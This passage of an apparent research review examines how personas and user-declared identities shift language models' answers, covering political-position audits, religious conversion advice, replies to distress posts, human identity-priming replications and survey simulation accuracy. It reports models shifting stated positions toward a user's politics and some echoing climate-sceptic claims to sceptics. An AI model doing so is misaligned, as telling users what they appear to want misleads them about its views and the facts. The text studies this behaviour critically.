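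An operator therefore can't rely on a persona to keep a chatbot's positions steady. The identity still had an effect when Fu and colleagues moved it from the system prompt to the user's message, although they tested this on only one model and 30 events.

Kunkel and colleagues, who used the same professional roles with both phrasings, found neither consistently stronger. Their measure is the average distance from the default (e₀, j₀) over six roles, where e is the score for emotional concern and j the score for considered judgment:

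sensitivity = (1/6) × Σ √[(eᵢ − e₀)² + (jᵢ − j₀)²]

The result is called persona sensitivity when the prompt uses "You are" and sycophancy sensitivity when it uses "I am". The term "sycophancy" is too strong, because the formula measures the size of a change but not its direction. A model that became greener when the user claimed to be a finance chief would get the same score as one that became less green by the same amount.

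Kunkel and colleagues describe the shifts as mirroring the user, but this may be simulation rather than flattery. Several of their questions are about the respondent's feelings, such as concern over the environment that future generations will inherit. When someone writes "I am a finance chief" and then submits such a question, the model may answer on that person's behalf.

### Whether the system answers at all

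People who discuss politics with a chatbot often reveal their side through their opinions, without naming a group. Timoneda imitated this in 7,500 conversations with six systems, using a preregistered design and main analyses. In the conversations on abortion, a scripted user mentioned an upcoming election, explained their view over several messages and thanked the system. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The five kinds of user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and each had 50 conversations with each system. In 50 more, the user asked the question without having revealed anything.

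Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each reply took a position and scored the positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Both were also among the systems under test, but the main results hold with either judge alone. A reply that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. For the replies that took a position, Timoneda estimated

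position = a + b × identity + c × presses

where identity runs from −2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal) and b is the movement towards the user per step. The last column of the table repeats the estimate with every refusal scored as 5, the midpoint.

| System | Took a position with strong liberals | Took a position with strong conservatives | Movement per step (b) | b with refusals as 5 |
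|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | – | – |

DeepSeek gave few direct answers, but they ranged from an average of 0.1 for strong conservatives to about 8 for liberal users. An audit that treats refusals as moderate answers would miss this and find that only GPT-5.5 adapts much. DeepSeek's replies also leaned toward the user's side before the question was asked, and those to the user's last statement of opinion averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

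Claude adapted mostly in which users it answered directly. Timoneda calls this unequal treatment by political identity, but the wording of the script may explain it instead. The strongly conservative user wanted abortion to be "completely illegal, no exceptions", and all of Claude's replies to that statement argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Claude may have been more willing to take a position because it was correcting an absolute claim. Some of its later answers to strongly conservative users leaned liberal and others conservative. The 65 direct answers are too few to show whether their content depended on the user.

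The same model could behave quite differently on another topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time whoever was asking. DeepSeek now took a position in most cases, and its average score ranged from 1.7 for users who strongly opposed independence to 9.8 for those who strongly supported it, on a scale where 10 is full support.

These results also suggest that the imbalance Törnberg and Schimmel found, with conservative users moving the answers much further than progressive ones, depends on the topic as well as on where the model starts. On Catalonia, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.1 with no information about the user, 2.8 for strong opponents of independence and 7.0 for strong supporters, so its answers moved between three and four times as far for the opponents. On abortion, its two shifts were nearly equal, at 2.0 points towards strong conservatives and 1.6 towards strong liberals.

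How a model adapts to its user can also change between versions. In February 2026, Grok 3's direct answers to strong liberals averaged 9.2 on abortion. By July, Grok 4.3's averaged 4.4. Both versions gave strong conservatives anti-abortion answers. With refusals scored as 5, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary audit would have shown little change.

### Settled questions and pizza

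Timoneda ran similar conversations on climate change, where there is wide scientific consensus. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers nearly the same answers, with averages less than 0.2 points apart on a ten-point scale. Gemma took a position in only about half of its replies to sceptics, but in nearly all of its replies to other users. Grok averaged 9.6 with an unknown user and 6.8 with a strong sceptic. In between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics, it said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. The results on vaccine safety were similar. When a user said that history judges the Nazis too harshly, all six systems still condemned Nazism.

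Pineapple on pizza served as a control topic with nothing at stake, and every system shifted its answers towards the user's opinion. Claude's average score was 4.5 with people who hated it and 8.2 with people who loved it. Timoneda concludes that the systems hold back on politics as a matter of policy, not because they are unable to adapt.

The first half of that conclusion is slightly overstated. Whether pineapple belongs on a pizza depends on who will eat it, so a good answer should take the user's taste into account. The control shows that the systems can use what a user has told them, but not that agreement about abortion would come from the same tendency or that developers deliberately suppressed that tendency.

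### Guns, which the user had not mentioned

Timoneda's users had already given their opinion on abortion, so most of the experiment tests what Fu and colleagues call the opinion trigger. The gun question at the end of the abortion conversations comes closer to testing inference from identity. The system first had to place the user on a scale from conservative to liberal. The user, who had not mentioned guns before, then asked whether people should "just have free access to guns".

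The systems often declined to place the user politically, but the placements they gave were broadly right. On a scale where 10 is liberal, GPT-5.5 put strong opponents of abortion at 0.3 on average and strong supporters of abortion rights at 8.4. But its answers on guns averaged 5.7 for the opponents and 5.5 for the supporters. In Fu and colleagues' terms, the model had inferred the user's politics but did not shift its answer.

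Only Grok's answers followed the user. Of its answers that took a position, 35% were a bare "Yes" to free access when the user strongly opposed abortion, compared with 6 or 7% when the user was undecided or had revealed nothing, and none when the user supported abortion rights. The effect on the average score is less certain because one of the two judges gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score. With that judge's scores alone, the effect is not statistically significant.

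This effect of identity is much weaker than the one Fu and colleagues found. Differences between the models are one possible reason. Another is that Fu and colleagues supplied a full profile and presented the task as an analysis for that user. Timoneda's gun question was also worded so strongly that a moderate of either party might say no. The two studies suggest that a model can have information about a user's politics without acting on it, and that the wording of the task affects whether it does.

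### Advice on changing religion

A model that simply adapted to its user would encourage any religious conversion the user seemed drawn to. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models prompts from a user who had belonged to one religion "for my entire life" and now felt drawn to another. The 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, gave 14 × 13 = 182 possible conversions. GPT 5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed well with those of six human raters on a sample of 28.

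For each religion r, Israelsen and colleagues compared the average rating when users wanted to join it (J) with the average when they wanted to leave it (L):

preference for r = J − L

Most models encouraged conversion on average, which fits the adaptation view, though Anthropic's models tended to discourage it. But J and L differed for some religions in every model, and they would be equal for every religion if models simply endorsed whatever the user was drawn to. Averaged over the 20 models, the replies most favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least favoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that "many people romanticize Buddhism" and asked whether the user had explored Catholic contemplative traditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution".

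Israelsen and colleagues caution that such differences are not necessarily bias. Religions vary in what they demand of members and in how readily they accept converts. When Claude warned a Jewish user about Jehovah's Witnesses, it cited former members' reports about the consequences of leaving, which a good adviser might also mention.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the user's identity, because the user is asking about their own lifelong religion. A model that discourages a Catholic from leaving the Church may be adapting to the user or expressing a favourable view of Catholicism. Separating the two would require a user who asks about Catholicism without belonging to it, or who mentions being Catholic while asking about something else.

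### Identities in messages of distress

Adaptation can go wrong even when the user hasn't asked for an opinion. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 1,307 real posts by people in distress, most of them expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They removed posts that already mentioned the identities under study, then added one sentence, such as "I'm Muslim," to the start of each post. Of the 15 sentences they used, nine named a marginalised group, four named a majority group (straight, cisgender, White or Christian), and two named an occupation (student or teacher). Six models answered every version of each post, including the one with no added sentence.

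The declared identity had almost no effect on how often replies recognised suicide risk or pointed to crisis services. Within each model, these rates differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. But the identity did affect how replies explained the distress. On the two sets of suicidal and self-harm posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6% and 8.7% of replies, and to a majority identity in 0.5% and 0.3%. For immigrants, the figures were 14% and 34%. When one writer worried about rent, the reply mentioned "financial worries" if the writer was White and "your immigration status" if the writer was an immigrant.

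Religion had a different effect. In replies to Muslim writers, the models blamed distress on being Muslim at most 1.6% of the time, but suggested a resource specific to the writer's identity 8 to 16% of the time. The models blamed distress on identity most often for immigrants, yet suggested such resources in fewer than 3% of replies to them.

The design may exaggerate the problem somewhat. People usually mention what they think is relevant, so even a careful human reader might suspect that someone who opens with "I'm an immigrant" sees a connection. That can't explain why "I'm White" in the same position had so little effect. The models were probably applying the real link between discrimination and poor mental health to a person who had given another reason.

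This fits a broader version of the adaptation view, in which the model infers what the user is like from a group label and tailors its replies to that inference. It isn't sycophancy, because the replies didn't agree with anything the user had said.

### When adapting is appropriate

Some answers ought to depend on the user. If a conservative Catholic asks how to respond to a dying parent who wants help to end their life, a useful reply might explain the Church's teaching and suggest talking to a priest. The same reply would be odd for an atheist. But if the model tells the Catholic that assisted dying should be illegal and the atheist that it should be legal, and presents each answer as its own considered judgment, it misleads at least one of them about its view. On climate change or vaccines, the model has reason to vary how it explains the facts to different users, but not which facts it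 gives as true.

It also matters whether the user supplied the information or the model guessed it. Fu and colleagues use "stereotype" neutrally, for any inference from a group to a member's opinion, and point out that such inferences can be statistically sound. They can still be wrong about the person. Suppose 70% of a group opposes a policy. A model simulating the group can vary its answers to represent the other 30%, but a model talking to one member can't determine that person's view from group membership alone. If it always assumes opposition, it will misjudge three in ten of these users, however accurate its information about the group. Algorithmic fidelity is therefore a strength in a survey simulator but not in an adviser.

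When a user's view matters and they haven't given it, the model can ask. For writers in distress, Goel and colleagues recommend acknowledging an identity and inviting the writer to say whether it plays a part, without asserting that it does. When they gave the models a protocol written with a clinician, the share of replies that blamed an identity fell below 1%. The replies also engaged less with identity in general, which could deprive some writers of help they would have welcomed.

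Users can't easily monitor this themselves because, as Timoneda points out, the difference appears only when conversations are compared. Someone who gets a balanced summary on abortion can't see that a user with other politics got a direct answer. Timoneda proposes that developers publish, for each new version of a model, how often it answers different kinds of users and how much its positions change depending on the user.

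## What reminders of identity do to people

Psychologists and economists have long studied how identity affects people's judgments. Their main method is priming, in which they expose people to a cue, such as a few religious words, and measure its effect on a later, separate task. If bringing an identity to mind changes people's moral choices a lot, large shifts in a model's answers when a prompt declares an identity might be a fair imitation of people, but if the effect on people is very small, those shifts need another explanation.

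### Norms and the weight on them

Many researchers explain priming effects with self-categorization theory. Each person belongs to several social categories, such as a religion, a gender and an occupation, and each category has norms about how its members should behave. According to the theory, people are influenced most by the norms of whichever category is salient, meaning prominent in their minds, at a given moment. A Catholic accountant might behave more like an accountant at the office and more like a Catholic after Mass.

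Benjamin, Choi and Fisher (2010), in *Religious Identity and Economic Behavior*, turned the theory into a formula. Let x be a choice, such as how much money to give away. Let p be what the person would choose if identity played no part, and n what the group's norm prescribes. The person picks the x that maximises

U = −(1 − w)(x − p)² − w(x − n)²

The first term is the cost of departing from one's own preference and the second is the cost of departing from the norm. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the person's tie to the group. Setting the derivative to zero gives

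x = (1 − w)p + wn

so the best choice is a weighted average of the preference and the norm. A reminder of the group temporarily raises w.

Suppose someone would prefer to give 50 cents, and their group's norm is to give a dollar. If they put a weight of 0.2 on the norm, they give 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 cents. If a reminder of their identity raises the weight to 0.4, they give 70 cents. If the norm were to give 20 cents, the same reminder would lower the gift from 44 cents to 38.

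The direction of the shift therefore shows whether the norm lies above or below the person's own preference. The size is harder to interpret, because a large shift could come from an extreme norm, an unusual preference, or a cue that had a strong effect on that person.

It is also ambiguous when a reminder has no effect. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of Koreans who like spicy food because they grew up with it. If there is no norm that a good Korean eats spicy food, a reminder of being Korean won't make them order more of it. A strictly kosher Jew will refuse pork with or without a reminder, because being offered pork already brings that identity to mind.

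This flexibility is a weakness when researchers don't know the norm in advance. If a reminder makes Catholics less generous, researchers can infer that the Catholic norm is less generous, and if it makes Catholics more generous, researchers can infer the opposite. Better tests use groups whose norms are well known. Benjamin and colleagues cite several whose results matched the theory's predictions. Students preferred more highbrow magazines and films when reminded that they were scholars than when reminded that they were socialites. Chinese Americans made more collectivist choices when their Chinese identity was salient than when their American identity was. In an experiment closer to moral judgment, science students expressed more favourable attitudes to practices like animal vivisection when reminded that they were scientists. These experiments date from 1994 to 2010, before psychologists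 commonly registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

### Protestants, Catholics and a dollar

Benjamin and colleagues tested whether religious identity affects economic behaviour by randomly choosing who received a religious reminder. Comparing Protestants with Catholics couldn't have isolated the effect of religious identity, because the two groups also differ in schooling, friends and much else.

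The reminder was a word puzzle. Participants received ten groups of five words and had to drop one word from each group and arrange the rest into a sentence. For half the participants, five of the ten solutions contained religious words, as in "she felt the spirit" and "the dessert was divine". In a pilot with 91 students, 47% of those who solved the religious puzzles then named religion among the five most important aspects of their identity, compared with 25% of the others. The religious puzzles did not significantly change how often students named any other identity, such as gender or nationality.

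The main experiment had 827 students at Cornell University, each of whom did only some of the tasks. In one task, 542 of them played a public goods game in anonymous groups of four. Each player had a dollar and could put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the four. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. Before choosing, the players guessed the others' average contribution, which served as a measure of trust.

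| Group | Gift without reminder | Gift with reminder | Change in gift expected from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestants and other Christians | 53 cents | 68 cents | +3 cents |
| Catholics | 70 cents | 52 cents | −12 cents |
| Jews | 56 cents | 57 cents | +8 cents |
| Atheists and agnostics | 49 cents | 61 cents | +9 cents |

The reminder raised Protestants' gifts by 15 cents and lowered Catholics' by 18, and both changes were statistically significant. Catholics seem to have given less mostly because they trusted the others less. They expected less from them, and once Benjamin and colleagues took this into account, the remaining drop of 7 cents was not significant. Protestants' expectations hardly changed, so they must have given more for some other reason.

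Both results agree with earlier claims that Protestantism encourages civic cooperation and Catholicism discourages it. Without a reminder, however, the Catholic students gave the most. The formula can account for this if Catholic students happened to be generous people with an ungenerous group norm, but that combination would be surprising.

The results for atheists and agnostics raise a further doubt about whether identity explains these effects, because these students had no religious identity to bring to mind. Their gifts rose by 12 cents, almost as much as the Protestants', although the change was just short of significance. They also became significantly more willing to gamble. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the puzzle may have reminded some of them of the religion they grew up in, but religious words might also affect people in ways unrelated to identity.

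Seven outcomes in four groups make 28 tests, and one or two of them would probably reach significance by chance. Benjamin and colleagues jointly tested the hypothesis that the reminder had no effect on any outcome in any group, and rejected it (p = 0.006). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the joint test can't show which of the individual effects are real.

One outcome that didn't change was giving in the dictator game, in which each of 563 students received a dollar and could give any part of it to an anonymous stranger. Without a reminder, the groups gave 14 to 22 cents on average. The reminder changed these averages by between −5 cents and +1 cent, and none of the changes was significant. This was unexpected because the puzzle used as the reminder had more than doubled gifts in the well-known experiment it came from.

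### Religious words and generosity

In *God Is Watching You*, Shariff and Norenzayan (2007) gave 50 people in Vancouver ten one-dollar coins each and told them to leave as many as they liked for a stranger. People who had first solved religious puzzles left $4.22 on average, while those who had done no puzzles left $1.84. In a second experiment, with 75 adults from the wider community, people left an average of $4.56 after religious puzzles and $2.56 after neutral ones.

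A third group in the second experiment solved puzzles with the words "civic", "jury", "court", "police" and "contract", and left $4.44. Reminders of secular institutions increased giving about as much as reminders of God. In the first experiment, atheists also left $2.95 more after the religious words. The second experiment used a stricter definition of atheism, and the effect on atheists was not significant.

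Shariff and Norenzayan suggested that the words activated ideas associated with generosity or made people feel that a supernatural being was watching them, rather than explaining their results by identity. The same ten puzzles have therefore been used as a reminder of God in one experiment and of being Protestant or Catholic in another. If the puzzles do affect behaviour, it isn't clear which reminder is responsible.

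Later experiments mostly found no effect, which makes this question less pressing. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) describes an earlier preregistered attempt by Gomes and McCullough to repeat the experiment with 650 people. The average gift was $4.28 after religious puzzles and $4.49 after neutral ones. FORRT's *God Is Watching You*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists a failed attempt with Japanese students in 2017.

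Shariff and Norenzayan replied that Gomes and McCullough's participants were unusually generous to begin with. Without any religious reminder, they gave away 45% of their money, whereas people in the earlier experiments gave 14 to 33%. If religion works by restraining selfishness, reminders of it can't have much effect on people who already give nearly half.

Billingsley and colleagues designed two new experiments to meet this objection and ran both online, where participants could be almost certain that nobody knew who they were. In the first, people in the neutral group gave away 27% of a dollar, within the range of the earlier experiments. In the second, participants could also take money from the stranger, and on average they took about 5 cents after neutral puzzles and 7.5 cents after religious ones. In both experiments, the religious puzzles didn't increase the generosity of either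 religious or non-religious people.

The table shows how much the religious puzzles changed the share of the money people gave away in the ordinary version of the game.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in share given |
|---|---|---|
| Shariff and Norenzayan, students | 50 | +24 points |
| Shariff and Norenzayan, community | 50 | +20 points |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 563 | −3 points |
| Gomes and McCullough | 650 | −2 points |
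| Billingsley and colleagues | 489 | −1 point |

The larger experiments are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the original one. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +1 points. Their participants did several tasks after the puzzles, so the reminder could have worn off, but the 222 who played the dictator game straight away showed no effect either.

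### What the published studies add up to

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it can detect effects that single experiments miss, but flaws in those experiments can also bias its result. If journals publish small experiments only when the results are striking, the pooled average will be too high.

Shariff and colleagues pooled 25 experiments on how reminders of religion (religious priming) affect helpful or generous behaviour. As Billingsley and colleagues report, the average effect was 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.18 after correcting for unpublished results. The reminders appeared to affect only religious people. When other researchers reanalysed the data using two corrections, one mostly confirmed the effect and the other reduced it to about zero.

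The correction that removed the effect uses the fact that small experiments have large standard errors. If results get published whatever they are, large and small experiments should find the same effect on average. If small experiments get published only when they find a big effect, then reported effects will grow with the standard error. Researchers therefore fit a line through the results,

reported effect = a + b × standard error

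and read off a, the effect predicted for an imaginary experiment with no error at all. This method may go too far, because small experiments can have larger effects for legitimate reasons. Researchers may, for instance, run more intensive procedures when they have fewer participants.

Billingsley and colleagues applied several such methods to nine dictator-game experiments that used hidden religious cues. The simple average effect on giving was 0.21 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. A correction that usually adjusts too little lowered it to 0.09, and one that usually adjusts too much lowered it to −0.13. The true effect is probably small, and may well be zero.

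The three preregistered experiments avoid this problem because the researchers committed to a plan before they saw any results. Together they gave an effect of −0.07, with a confidence interval of −0.12 to −0.01. The interval is so narrow mainly because the three results happened to be almost identical, and the samples are too small to measure an effect that precisely. The combined result therefore isn't good evidence that religious words make people slightly meaner.

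### Open reminders

Prompts state identities openly, so experiments with open reminders are more relevant to language models than those that hide the reminder in a puzzle. Billingsley and colleagues had some participants write an essay about their beliefs and feelings about God and their religion, while others wrote on a neutral subject. Among religious people, those who wrote about religion gave about 6 cents more of their dollar than those who wrote on the neutral subject. In the version of the game that allowed taking, the essay's effect was about the same size, roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

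Neither result was statistically significant, and Billingsley and colleagues conclude only that an open reminder may have a small effect on religious people. The groups analyzed in the first experiment were also unequal, with 152 people who had written the neutral essay but only 88 who had written the religious one. If more people dropped out or failed the checks when they had to write about religion, those who remained may have been more conscientious, and perhaps more generous, from the start.

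The largest test of an open reminder concerned cheating. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely had reported that students cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments than after trying to recall ten books they had read at school. Both groups then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, with a chance of earning $10 per grid. Some students could tear out and keep the page with their work, so nobody could check how many grids they had solved. Among these students, those who had recalled books reported solving 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled commandments reported 2.77. Students who couldn't cheat solved about 3.1, whichever they had recalled.

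*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of 25 laboratories in North America, Europe, Turkey and Israel that repeated the experiment, following a plan the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in the 19 laboratories that met its conditions. Students with a chance to cheat reported 0.11 more solved grids after recalling commandments than after recalling books (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31), opposite to the predicted direction. With all 25 laboratories and 5,786 students, the difference was 0.17 in the same direction. Recalling commandments did not reduce cheating more in laboratories with more religious students, though laboratory averages may conceal differences between individual students.

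However, there was very little cheating for a reminder to prevent. After recalling books, students who could cheat reported solving only 0.15 more grids on average than students who couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original experiment. The replication is therefore strong evidence that the original result isn't reliable, but weaker evidence that a moral reminder has no effect on people otherwise inclined to cheat.

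Religious reminders have also failed to make people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two of the nine studies in a 2015 article, all of which had supported the idea that thinking of God makes people bolder, perhaps because they expect protection. With 1,104 participants and a preregistered plan, neither replicated. This is a reason to be careful with Benjamin and colleagues' finding, itself only marginally significant, that the puzzles made Catholics more willing to gamble.

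The evidence on professional identity, like that on religion, is disputed. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, paid bankers for winning coin tosses that nobody else could see. Bankers first asked about their job reported winning about 58% of the tosses, compared with 52% for those asked about other things. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, did not find this effect among bankers elsewhere. Cohn and colleagues replied that many banks had refused to take part, possibly including those with a dishonest culture. The weighted-norm formula allows for this, because two banks can have different norms, but it would also have allowed for the opposite result.

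### How a prompt differs from a reminder

People in these experiments already had or lacked a religion or a profession, so the cue told them nothing new about themselves. By contrast, when a language model reads "You are a conservative Catholic", that sentence may be the only information it has about the person it should portray. In the formula, a reminder raises the weight on the norms of a group that someone already belongs to. A prompt also determines the group, and may leave the model to work out the person's own preferences.

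Experiments on people usually hide the identity cue, but a model can always read it in the prompt. Only four of Benjamin and colleagues' participants guessed that the study had anything to do with religion, and the researchers excluded those four because they were worried about demand effects, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants. A model told "You are a conservative Catholic" is supposed to do what the prompt appears to ask for.

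Telling a model to adopt an identity is more like giving an actor a part than priming a person, since an actor can play a part convincingly without being primed. For model-side identities and simulated respondents, a better human comparison is the participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment who answered as they imagined a member of another group would. When a user declares an identity, such as "I am a conservative", the model is in the position of a listener, so the relevant question is how a human adviser would respond.

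Given these differences, the weak results in people don't cast doubt on the large shifts in models. No reminder is likely to make a person answer a questionnaire like an extreme authoritarian, as models did when given Bućan and colleagues' strongest persona, but a person could easily answer that way if asked to.

In the better experiments on giving and cheating, reminders of religion appear to hardly change people's moral choices. These results count against the argument that a model's answers shift when a prompt mentions religion because people's choices shift in the same way. However, the experiments tested behaviour with small sums of money, and a reminder might matter more for opinions on contested subjects such as abortion.

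Identity can still matter when reminders of it have weak effects. As Benjamin and colleagues note, reminding people of their religion doesn't test how they would differ if they had been raised in another one. In Billingsley and colleagues' experiments, religious people gave 7 to 9 cents more than non-religious people, even though the hidden reminders had no effect. A simulation of these two groups should reproduce that lasting difference, without making the believers more generous each time the prompt mentions their faith.

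### Where the comparison still helps

The formula describes a compromise between a starting point and a norm, and nothing in the arithmetic requires the starting point to belong to a person. If a model's default answer takes the place of the personal preference, the shift is

shift = w × (norm − default)

so an identity moves the answer further when the group's norm is further from the default. This fits the larger shifts that right-wing identities often caused in models with left-leaning defaults. Comparing the sizes of two shifts doesn't reveal which identity the model takes more seriously, just as a comparison between Protestants and Catholics doesn't reveal which group was more responsive to the puzzle.

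The formula also suggests how a model could exaggerate and flatten a group at the same time. Suppose that the members of a party share a norm but differ in their own preferences, and that these preferences have the same average and spread in both parties. Then

gap between the parties = w × (norm of one party − norm of the other)

spread within a party = (1 − w) × spread of personal preferences

A higher weight on the group norm widens the gap between groups and narrows the spread within them. Bang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-Sol placed the American parties 2.2 times as far apart as they really are, with 41% of the real spread within each party. A weight of 0.33 in people and 0.73 in the model would produce both figures. This is only an illustration, since two adjustable weights can be made to fit two such numbers. But it shows that giving too much weight to what a group stands for,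 and too little to what its members are otherwise like, is enough to produce both the exaggeration and the flattening.

Michailidis and colleagues similarly suspect that a party label is more salient in a prompt than in a real person's mind. The preregistered experiments suggest that an extra reminder of identity makes little difference to people's generosity or honesty. Researchers could therefore test whether a model treats an identity as people treat theirs by giving it a full description of a person, including their religion, and varying only how often or how recently the prompt mentions the religion. Repeating the religion adds no information about the person, so a large change in the answers would suggest that the model is responding to the label's prominence.

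When an identity has no effect, researchers can still learn something by asking why. If no political group has a norm about quarrels between flatmates, the models in Xiao and colleagues' experiment were right to ignore ideology, just as a reminder of being Korean shouldn't change anyone's taste for spicy food. Assisted dying is more like the offer of pork, because the Catholic Church has an explicit teaching on it, and a devout Catholic would probably think of that teaching as soon as the question came up. Reminding this person that they are Catholic should therefore have little effect on their answer, but a model should answer quite differently once it is told that it is answering for a Catholic.

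## Whether simulated groups answer as the real groups do

A model should answer differently when simulating a Catholic than when simulating an atheist, and surveys of real Catholics and atheists show how their answers differ. Comparing the model's answers with these surveys can show how accurately a declared identity changes them, but only if we distinguish between several kinds of accuracy.

### Five levels of accuracy

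Suppose that 200 people, half of them weekly churchgoers, answer one question about assisted dying and another about legalising cannabis. A quarter of the churchgoers and three quarters of the others support assisted dying. On cannabis, both groups split evenly, and people's answers have nothing to do with their view of assisted dying. A model then simulates all 200, but has every churchgoer oppose both measures and everyone else support both. (The numbers are invented.)

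| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Overall support for assisted dying | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between the two groups | 50 points | 100 points |
| Members who disagree with their group's majority | 25% | 0% |
| Support for legal cannabis among supporters and opponents of assisted dying | 50% and 50% | 100% and 0% |
| Individuals whose answer on assisted dying the model gets right | | 75% |

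The simulated overall averages match the real ones exactly on both questions, but the group-level results are all wrong. One measure of this error is eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. On assisted dying, churchgoing explains 25% of the variation among real people and 100% among simulated ones.

In the last row, 75% is the highest score possible for anyone who knows only whether a person went to church. To get as many individuals right as possible, a model has to answer "oppose" for every churchgoer and "support" for everyone else. A simulation based on so little information therefore can't both maximize individual accuracy and match the split of answers within each group. If it instead had a random quarter of the churchgoers support assisted dying and a random quarter of the others oppose it, both groups would have the right split, but only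 62.5% of individual answers would be correct.

Which level matters depends on the purpose. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that a pilot study needs only the direction of an effect, while a researcher planning a sample size also needs its magnitude and the spread of the answers. Replacing human respondents requires accuracy at every level. Errors in how answers relate to each other are easy to overlook, but they can produce false findings when a researcher combines several questions into one scale.

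### The early criticism

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of many American demographic groups. The models resembled some groups much more than others, especially younger and more liberal people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

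In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT simulate respondents to a large American election survey and rate political and social groups on feeling thermometers. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one. This is a loose test, because a standard deviation covers much of the disagreement among real people, but the averages were plausible. However, the answers varied too little, and they led to wrong conclusions in regressions, which estimate how much an answer changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay fixed. According to *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025), 48% of these estimates differed substantially from those in the human data, and 32% of the ones that differed had the opposite direction. Small changes in wording also altered the answers, and the same prompt gave different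 results three months later.

Newer models still have some of this instability. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reversed the order of the answer options in an American survey, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 10% of its answers. When they ran the same prompt twice, it changed 1% of its answers.

### Where newer models do well and badly

*SimBench* combines 20 datasets of human answers and gives each model a score based on total variation distance:

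score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / distance of an even spread from people)

A model scores 100 if its answers match the real group's perfectly, and 0 if it spreads them evenly over the options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The models date from early 2025 or before, and scores rose with model size and general knowledge, so current models probably do better. Letting models reason for longer didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to 39.5 when it could think before answering.

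The models did best on ordinary opinion questions. Claude scored 67 on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, which suggests that their criticism applies less to group averages than it once did. The models scored lowest on questions about risky choices, jokes and Machiavellian attitudes. Developers train assistants not to be manipulative, which may make it harder for the assistants to predict how many people are manipulative.

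Moral questions appear at both ends of the ranking. The five best entries scored between 44 and 71 on a set of classic moral dilemmas, but all five scored below zero on the driverless-car dilemmas, which Kim and colleagues also used, and Claude scored −38. A negative score is easier to get when people are closely divided, because an even spread of answers is then nearly right. Even so, success on one kind of moral dilemma evidently doesn't carry over to another.

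Naming a group made the predictions worse. *SimBench* compared each model's score for a whole population with its score for one group within it, on the same questions:

| Group defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
| Political party or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The benchmark uses questions on which groups differ especially strongly, so the drops would probably be smaller on a typical questionnaire. The drops also don't show what went wrong. If devout people differ a lot from the general population, a model will lose points whether it ignores their devoutness or exaggerates it.

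Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models exaggerate how closely people's answers follow their politics. They gave four models the profiles of real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. When the models stated percentages, their overall distributions for the American questions were close to the real ones. But politics explained 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers about gender roles, compared with about 10% among real people. For confidence in banks, it explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 1.5% among real people.

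These are extreme cases. For a typical pairing of question and characteristic in the American survey, the models overstated the share by 3 to 10 percentage points. One of the two prompts also included the instruction to "predict how this specific person would answer". Giving a best guess for each person removes disagreement within groups, even if the model could represent that disagreement. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the models also exaggerated when the other prompt called for probabilities.

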